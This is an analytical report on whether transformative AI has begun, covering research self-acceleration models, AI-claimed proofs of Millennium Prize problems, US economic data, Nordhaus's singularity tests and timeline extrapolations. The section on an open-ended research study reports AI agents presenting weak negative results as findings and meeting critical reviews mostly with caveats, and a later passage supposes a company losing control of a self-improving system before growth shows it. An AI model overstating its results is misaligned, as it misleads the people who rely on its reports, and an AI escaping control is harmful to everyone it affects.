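Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI progress would now accelerate without any more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast methods improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
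- **Gain in ability from better methods:** about 6.5. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index.
- **Gain in research effort from more able AI:** almost unknown. This is the number they solve for.

The missing number must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

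The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, the benefits of AI for engineers were still doubtful. Even if productivity had quadrupled over those 16 points, each point would have added only about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

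The gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that AI methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If staff had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold.

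The 9% is also an average. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. Each of the first 12 would have added 6% and each of the last four 19%, so the loop would have passed the threshold even though the average was still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their paper is decent evidence that one had not begun by the middle of 2026, but it does not exclude the possibility.

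### A test of open-ended research

Most tests of AI as a researcher use tasks that a computer can score, such as training a small model faster, and AI agents often beat experts on them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also handle questions with no such score. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to the web and to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

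The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of the credit unspent. As instructed, they had AI tools review their drafts. None of the reviews, over dozens of rounds, recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

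Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models now have successors, so the experiments need to be repeated on the newer models.

Anonymous peer review would avoid the graders' bias. AI-written papers have already passed it at a workshop in 2025 and, according to the paper's developer, at a main conference. But developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one. When NeurIPS once ran its review twice, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have failed the second time.

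The experiment fits Amdahl's law fairly well. AI took over the engineering, and judgement became the slow part. This is also the main reason the philosopher Toby Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion. In his view, AI research also depends on choosing experiments, noticing conceptual problems and inventing new designs, which AI has not shown it can do. Even if it could, he expects that progress might level off as the problems became more complex. He thinks the outcome depends largely on whether AI advances mostly through many small, measurable improvements, which current systems may be able to make, or through rare creative ideas.

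Ord still considers an explosion credible, and he worries that even a temporary speed-up could squeeze five years of progress into one. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers cites tentative extrapolations to mid-2028, which are some reason to take the faster possibility seriously. But AI would have to overcome the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found before it could automate months-long projects, so repeating their test each year would be a good check.

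### Is science speeding up?

Clark made a broader claim, that AI is starting to speed up science as a whole. He said that research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, and that AI could reverse the decline. He cited viruses that researchers designed with AI, drugs designed largely by AI that are now in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These are real uses of AI in research, but a drug in a trial may still fail. He also cited proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

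A mathematical result can be announced, formally checked by computer, or accepted by mathematicians who understand it. Confusing these has already caused embarrassment. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions unknown to the person who runs a website of Erdős problems. Later claims have been much stronger. Ord, who is not an enthusiast, was impressed when AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics.

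The three most prominent results of the autumn of 2026 concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In early December they stood as follows:

| Problem | Announced | Formally checked | Accepted by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | By OpenAI on 8 September | Yes, but the checked proof differs from the written one | Not yet, though it appears correct |
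| Yang–Mills, existence part only | By OpenAI on 26 October | Yes, a committee was satisfied on 10 November | Not yet, and critics dispute what it proves |
| Riemann Hypothesis | By Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on 20 November | Yes, on 21 November | Not yet, because nobody fully understands the proof |

The formal checks used Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel tests every step of a proof against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians trust Lean, even though it has had bugs, because programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

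The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a readable proof. The day after, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it, on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann Hypothesis says. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it.
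2. The code runs without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that very statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step is valid. Several separate checking programs agreed.

The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly proved. The certificate does not cover the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. He works for Anthropic, which had gone public that week, but his interests matter little here because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

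Acceptance will take much longer. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that a prize requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found a proof by AI "slightly unsatisfying". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof has been formally verified, but it expects that understanding the proof will be arduous for people and has not decided whether to pay.

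The weak point of the Navier–Stokes proof is the match between its code and the written version. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people have not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence as the Riemann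 proof. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

The Yang–Mills claim is the weakest of the three because the theorem may not answer the official question. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize problem asks for a proof that it exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims only the existence part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI convened were satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem. They published the code, about a million lines of it, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills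 Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem explicitly rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. A proof checker can't settle this dispute because it tests whether a statement follows from the axioms, not whether that statement answers the official problem.

On the same day in October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture is about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and the hypothesis is a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output on both so that experts could start working out what the results mean.

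### Measuring the rate of discovery

TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*, a Turkish news report, points out that people solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, while AI will have solved two in three months if the proofs hold. That is a rate of eight a year, about 200 times the human rate. But the three months begin around the first success, which inflates the rate. If we count from the launch of ChatGPT instead, AI would have solved two in four years, which is still 13 times the human rate. At the human rate, the chance of two or more solutions in four years is only about 1%.

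This is fairly good evidence that mathematics has sped up, partly because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed its list long before anyone knew which problems AI could solve. But it depends on very few events. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the proof is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time without AI, and AI's contribution falls to one problem in four years. At the old rate, that would happen by chance about one time in seven.

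A real speed-up in mathematics may not extend to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance quickly where computers can check the answers, and they predicted that long-standing mathematical puzzles would be solved while progress in messier fields was slow. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann Hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work of improving AI models, in which case faster AI progress could follow within months, but adds that nobody knows. The agents that failed at open-ended AI research lacked judgement about what was worth doing, and a famous problem requires much less of that judgement because people have already decided it is worth solving.

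A longer list would give a better measure for mathematics. A panel could choose 200 open problems in January 2027, check the literature to confirm they are open, and count how many solutions specialists accept each year. If mathematicians had solved four problems a year from a similar 2015 list and solved 12 a year from the new one, the rate of discovery would have tripled. The panel should count only accepted solutions, because formal proofs can accumulate faster than anyone learns from them.

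In other sciences, the natural measure is the yearly improvement in something useful, such as the energy a battery can store. That improvement should be compared with the research effort behind it. Suppose batteries improve by 5% a year on $1 billion of research, and by 6% after AI arrives and spending doubles. Batteries are improving faster, but each dollar produces less improvement, and the extra money may explain the whole gain. Clark's claim that AI will reverse the fall in research productivity will hold only if the yearly rate of improvement grows faster than spending, including spending on AI.

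AI research already has such a measure, which is how efficiently developers can train a model as good as GPT-2. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this efficiency rose about 700-fold between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the rate rose to fivefold a year and stayed there, while staff and chips grew no faster than before, AI would be the most likely cause. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so the companies would have to publish the same figure for large models.

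An experiment could show the cause more directly. A company could give its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to the rest, then compare how much each group improves the company's AI. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. For evidence that is easier to gather in the meantime, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If a manager says that twice the researchers would hardly help, her team is short of computing power, so adding AI researchers would hardly help either.

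## Checking whether the economy and work have changed

American data from late 2026 show that companies are spending enormous sums on AI and that more of them use it every month, but they don't yet show a transformed economy. Output per hour grew by about 2% over the past year, an ordinary rate, and the clearest sign of lost jobs is among a fairly small group of young workers. The large effects may come soon or take decades.

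### Which figures should move first

If transformative AI has begun to arrive, six kinds of figures should change, roughly in the order below. The delays are rough guesses, and the last two are the most disputed.

| Series | Delay after a useful system exists | Newest American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | None, since companies build ahead of demand | Spending on information-processing equipment rose at a yearly rate of 37.4% in July–September 2026 |
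| Adoption | Months to years | 24.6% of businesses used AI around the end of September 2026 |
| Productivity on single tasks | Months | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, software releases up by 30% |
| Employment in exposed jobs | A year or more | Employment of workers aged 22–25 is 19% below that of their peers |
| Productivity of the whole economy | Years to decades | Up 2.1% in the year to July–September 2026 |
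| Growth of total output | Years to decades | A yearly rate of 3.4% in July–September 2026 |

Growth can also rise early because companies are building data centres, which adds to national output in the year of construction even if nobody ever finds a use for the machines. An analyst who sees growth rise should therefore check whether productivity is rising too, especially in industries that use AI rather than sell it.

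### Investment

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, and they use the spending to work out how large a productivity boom would justify it. The spending is therefore good evidence of what the firms expect, but much weaker evidence that the boom will come, because firms can be wrong and each may spend partly for fear of falling behind the others.

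An extra $380 billion is about 1.2% of American output, so the spending alone could noticeably raise growth. The actual boost is smaller because some of the money buys imported equipment, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and software investment at 9.6%. In Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* (2026), some economists said the growth figure probably misrepresented the economy because AI spending has become so dominant.

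### Adoption and the change of question

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about their use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery whose bookkeeper checks invoices with a chatbot would count under the new question but probably not under the old one.

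The new wording greatly increased reported AI use. In September 2025, between about 7% and 13% of firms reported using AI, depending on their size, according to a chart by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Two months later, 17.3% of all firms did. Joining the two series would produce a sudden jump in autumn 2025 caused only by the change in the question, and a test for structural breaks would date that jump precisely.

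It is safer to compare figures from the same question. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption under the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new one, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). That is about 49% a year, so percentage growth may have slowed, as it usually does once a share is no longer tiny. Short dips are weak evidence of a lasting decline. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, but a year later 40.7% of firms with at least 250 workers were using AI.

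Other surveys give very different answers because they count different things. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, using data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may also be untypical. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey but also weights each firm by its number of workers. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate in working hours.

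| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs group that use AI | 86% | August 2026 |
| Small businesses in that group with AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% | August 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for AI | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| People who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
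| Firms that use AI, each counted once | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 5.7% | Mid-2025 |

Working hours are the most useful of these measures for judging a transformation, because most of the others count someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a week as a user. But the estimate in hours is also the oldest.

Firms' plans give an early indication of AI use over the next six months. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' expected use with their actual use. In 2023, firms overestimated how much they would use AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and about 21% did.

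### Faster tasks and missing jobs

AI's help should be easiest to measure in programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law can explain the gap between the first two figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, coding must have taken about 36% of the time behind a release, and design, testing and decisions the rest. The missing rise in downloads is more worrying for anyone expecting an economic boom, because software that nobody uses adds little to the economy.

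For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for lost jobs in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the most exposed ones, such as programming and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen since late 2022, while employment of their older colleagues had held steady or grown. The August 2026 update found that employment of young workers in these occupations was 19% behind that of their peers, but it found no widespread displacement.

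Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline among beginners. The exposed occupations are mostly desk jobs, which people can often do from home. Beginners may learn less without experienced colleagues beside them, so employers with remote staff may prefer people who already know the job. The 2025 study found similar results after leaving out occupations suited to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to explain everything. The timing also fits AI better, since remote work spread in 2020 and the decline began around ChatGPT's launch. But the hiring boom of 2021 could have hidden an earlier effect of remote work, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A better test would compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If beginners fared worse only in the exposed jobs, remote work could not be the reason.

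Even if AI caused the whole decline, national employment figures would hardly show it. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them is about 0.4% of all jobs.

Few employers report cutting staff because of AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added staff. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026), The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of the paper by Bonney and colleagues, puts AI-related job cuts at 2%. These answers are compatible with the Stanford result, because employers can stop hiring junior workers without cutting existing staff.

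Productivity data offer a simple check on claims of mass replacement, because output per hour would have to jump if machines took over many jobs while output held up. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Ray Kurzweil, who was puzzled that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output at American businesses outside farming rose by 2.3% and hours worked rose by 0.2%. The information and communication industries come closer to the pattern expected from mass replacement. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst at Capital Economics told clients that output in these industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and he credited AI with a large contribution. He also thought that earlier job cuts were probably a correction after too much hiring in the pandemic.

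### Productivity and growth

American productivity grew at a yearly rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide, though. The first report for the third quarter of 2025 gave 4.9%, as RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) records, but growth for the whole year was 2.3%, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report. The same report gives 3.2% for 2024. Growth over the latest four quarters was 2.1%, so productivity growth has slowed while AI has been spreading.

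Productivity growth looks stronger over a longer period. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Over almost seven years, that difference has made output per hour nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it.

By a rough calculation, AI might have raised the economy's productivity by only about 1.1% so far. This assumes that people use it in 5.7% of working hours and get 20% more done in those hours. Spread over three years, the gain is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide.

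Total output grew at yearly rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4% in the first three quarters of 2026. These figures are provisional. The government twice estimated second-quarter growth at 1.5% before raising it to 2.2%, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). That 0.7-point revision is larger than AI's likely contribution in the calculation above.

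### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which a journal published in 2021, worked out what the economy should look like before growth explodes. His model starts from a standard equation:

growth of output = α × (growth in the amount of capital + growth in its productivity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

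In a competitive economy, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If labour is constant and the amount and productivity of capital together grow by 13% a year, output grows by 5.2% a year when α is 0.4 and by 10.4% when α is 0.8. Companies invest part of their output in more capital, so a larger α also makes capital grow faster.

Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of capital and businesses respond by using 12.5% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. If the elasticity is above 1, production relies more and more on computing as it gets cheaper, and α approaches 1. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and further progress in computing eventually has little effect. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising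 by 10% a year, growth in Nordhaus's simulation accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although almost all income goes to capital.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of them in July 2026.

| If a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's update |
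|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to get |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: slow since 1970 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but over 80 years from the critical level | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly | Dropped, because a singularity could push the ratio either way |
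| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years from the critical level | One strong and two mild results |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth, which shows up outside the computer industry | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share passed 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so he projected that it would reach 80% around 2100. Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else. At 0.47 points a year, that 47% would take another 70 years to reach 80%, which barely changes Nordhaus's date. Reaching 80% by 2030 would require a rise of more than eight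 points a year.

Stanford's tracker adds other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. In July it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". An indicator counts as mild above the 80th percentile of the values expected from pre-2020 data, and as strong above the 95th. By chance alone, about two or three of the 12 should be at least mild. Six would be surprising if the indicators were independent, but three of them measure closely related kinds of computing capital.

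The ratings are also poor evidence for a start date in 2022 or later. The method compares each indicator with its fitted level in 2010, so a steady rise between 2010 and 2019 counts as evidence of transformation. Both indicators rated "strong", capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue old upward trends. Nordhaus warned that the rise in capital's share might come partly from housing or measurement errors.

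Nordhaus's distant dates are also fragile because they extend past trends, while the worry about AI is that a machine able to replace workers would change the trend. The elasticity need not stay near 1 once such machines exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites Nordhaus's result but adds that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute for labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in finite time even though each additional piece of data may be worth much less than the last. These models show what would follow from full substitution, but not when it would happen. Nordhaus's tests are much better at detecting a singularity that builds up over decades than one that starts with an invention.

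### What a $44 trillion economy would take

Jack Clark's scenario has American output near $44 trillion in 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. Taking $30 trillion as the starting point and four years for the rise, the implied growth is:

(44 ÷ 30)^(1/4) − 1 = 0.10, or about 10% a year

At the 3.4% rate of the third quarter of 2026, output would reach only about $34 trillion. If Clark's figures include inflation of 3% a year, real growth would be closer to 7%, still about twice the third quarter's rate. Hours worked are hardly growing, so almost all of the increase would have to come from productivity.

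An observer could give up on the scenario by the end of 2028 unless growth had begun to rise sharply. If output grows by 3% in the first year, it must grow by 12.5% in each of the other three to reach $44 trillion in 2030. If it grows by 3% in each of the first two years, it must grow by almost 18% in each of the last two.

Growth in Clark's scenario is half what Nordhaus requires for a singularity and well below the 19% a year in Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Clark could therefore be entirely right about 2030, and growth would still not meet either test.

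### The case for a long delay

The economist Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that important technologies can take decades to raise productivity. Power stations began supplying American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They reached half about two decades later. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do this, so the change had to wait for old buildings to wear out, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

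Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity may fall before it rises. Companies that take up a new technology spend heavily on training, data and new procedures, and statisticians count little of this as output. For example, a firm with 100 workers might produce $10 million a year. If it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI, sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have created something valuable. The next year, all 100 return to their normal work and produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the previous year's figure left out the value of the redesign.

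In February 2026 Fortune reported a claim that the United States had entered the "harvest phase" of this curve, when earlier spending pays off. Productivity growth has not risen since then, so the claim has little support. A J-curve is also hard to refute while it is happening, because people can interpret a rise in productivity as the harvest and the lack of one as a sign that companies are still investing. Anyone who relies on it should say in advance how long the dip may last.

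In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, with no decisive moment. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they allow for very large effects eventually. They distinguish the invention of better methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Different factors limit the speed of each. Before a hospital can use a model for diagnosis, even one that scores well on an exam, somebody has to test it on patients, fit it into the doctors' routine and settle who is liable for mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it is a mistake to choose a single start date for transformative AI.

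The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than motors. Firms can use a chatbot without rebuilding their offices, and a developer can improve it for every customer overnight. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers AI's speed of adoption unprecedented even among the computing revolutions of the last fifty years. The Census figures partly support this. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. That factor was about 1.16 for electric power in factories and has recently been about 1.65 for AI in American firms. At that rate, more than half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2028.

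This comparison overstates AI's progress because it sets electricity's share of all factory power against the share of firms that use AI at all. A firm where one accountant uses AI counts as much as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it. But the share of working hours spent using AI is also rising quickly, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. The reply is therefore convincing about access and early use, but much less convincing about reorganisation, which produced most of electricity's gains.

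The argument that adoption is slow is also weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it. If AI took over AI research, capabilities could advance very far while hospitals were still testing last year's system. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right that the economy changes slowly but wrong about how fast the technology advances.

### What flat figures can rule out

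Flat productivity figures rule out large effects now, but not small ones. Suppose yearly productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point around a known average. If AI added two points a year, we could probably detect it from a single year of data. If it added half a point, we would need about 16 years, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. So the 2026 figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the American economy as a whole, but almost no evidence against the claim that it has begun to.

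The 2026 productivity figures are also weak evidence about who is right about the future. If someone who expects slow diffusion had given ordinary growth in 2026 a 95% chance, and someone who expects an explosion by 2030 had given it 60%, ordinary growth would favour the slower view by only about 1.6 to 1. If both had expected ordinary growth until 2029, the 2026 figures could not help choose between them.

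Growth may also pick up only after the point of no return, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo rejected GDP as an indicator in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020). Suppose a company automates its own research in January 2028 and by December has a system it can't control. The company had planned to sell the system in 2029, and customers would have needed another year to put it to work. Growth would have picked up in 2030, two years after the last chance to prevent the loss of control.

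## Justifying a year that lies ahead

Anyone who expects transformative AI to begin in a particular future year has to explain why not five years earlier or later. Most analysts extend a trend until it crosses a threshold, estimate when AI companies will run short of chips and researchers, or rely on other people's forecasts. These methods can support a range of years, but not one specific year. Recent forecasts for AI that takes over programming centre on 2028 to 2030. Forecasts for AI that can do nearly all desk work range from the late 2020s to past the middle of the century.

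### Extending a trend to a threshold

In March 2026 the best AI system had a time horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Suppose an analyst decides that transformative AI will begin when the horizon reaches one working month, or 167 hours. She first works out how many doublings that takes:

doublings = log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon) = log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

A working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from the middle of March 2026 gives these dates:

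| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months (several later estimates) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates span three years. Recent results favour the faster rates, but even if the rate were known exactly, the date would depend on whether the chosen horizon is a month or a year. That choice moves the date by ten months at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table moves one doubling time earlier.

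She also has to choose a success rate. Few employers would keep an engineer who failed at half of his assignments. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by Benjamin Todd, the best models of September 2026 could do tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Getting from there to tasks of a working month would take 5.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would get there in August 2028, 15 months later than at 50% success.

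The threshold is a guess because nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace people. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals, while a month of an engineer's work includes finding out what colleagues want and deciding what to build. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how easily the guess can change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of this forecasting group, had thought AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace the programmers at an AI company. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the AI Futures Project was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

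Todd applies the same method to revenue. The leading AI companies have annualized revenue of about $100 billion, which has been growing at least threefold a year. If it continues to triple each year, it will reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030, and he thinks systems that earn that much could probably do most remote work. At 5.5-fold growth, the rate for 2026 so far, it would reach $10 trillion by the middle of 2029. He says the $10 trillion threshold is only an order-of-magnitude guess. If revenue triples each year, a threshold of $1 trillion would be reached in late 2028, and one of $100 trillion, close to world output, in early 2033.

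The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of the method, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

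Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That leaves 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. The threshold matters much less here, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. What matters is how much AI helps today:

- If uplift is already 4, the average estimate of Anthropic's staff in an April survey, the date is September 2027.
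- If it is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date is spring 2030.

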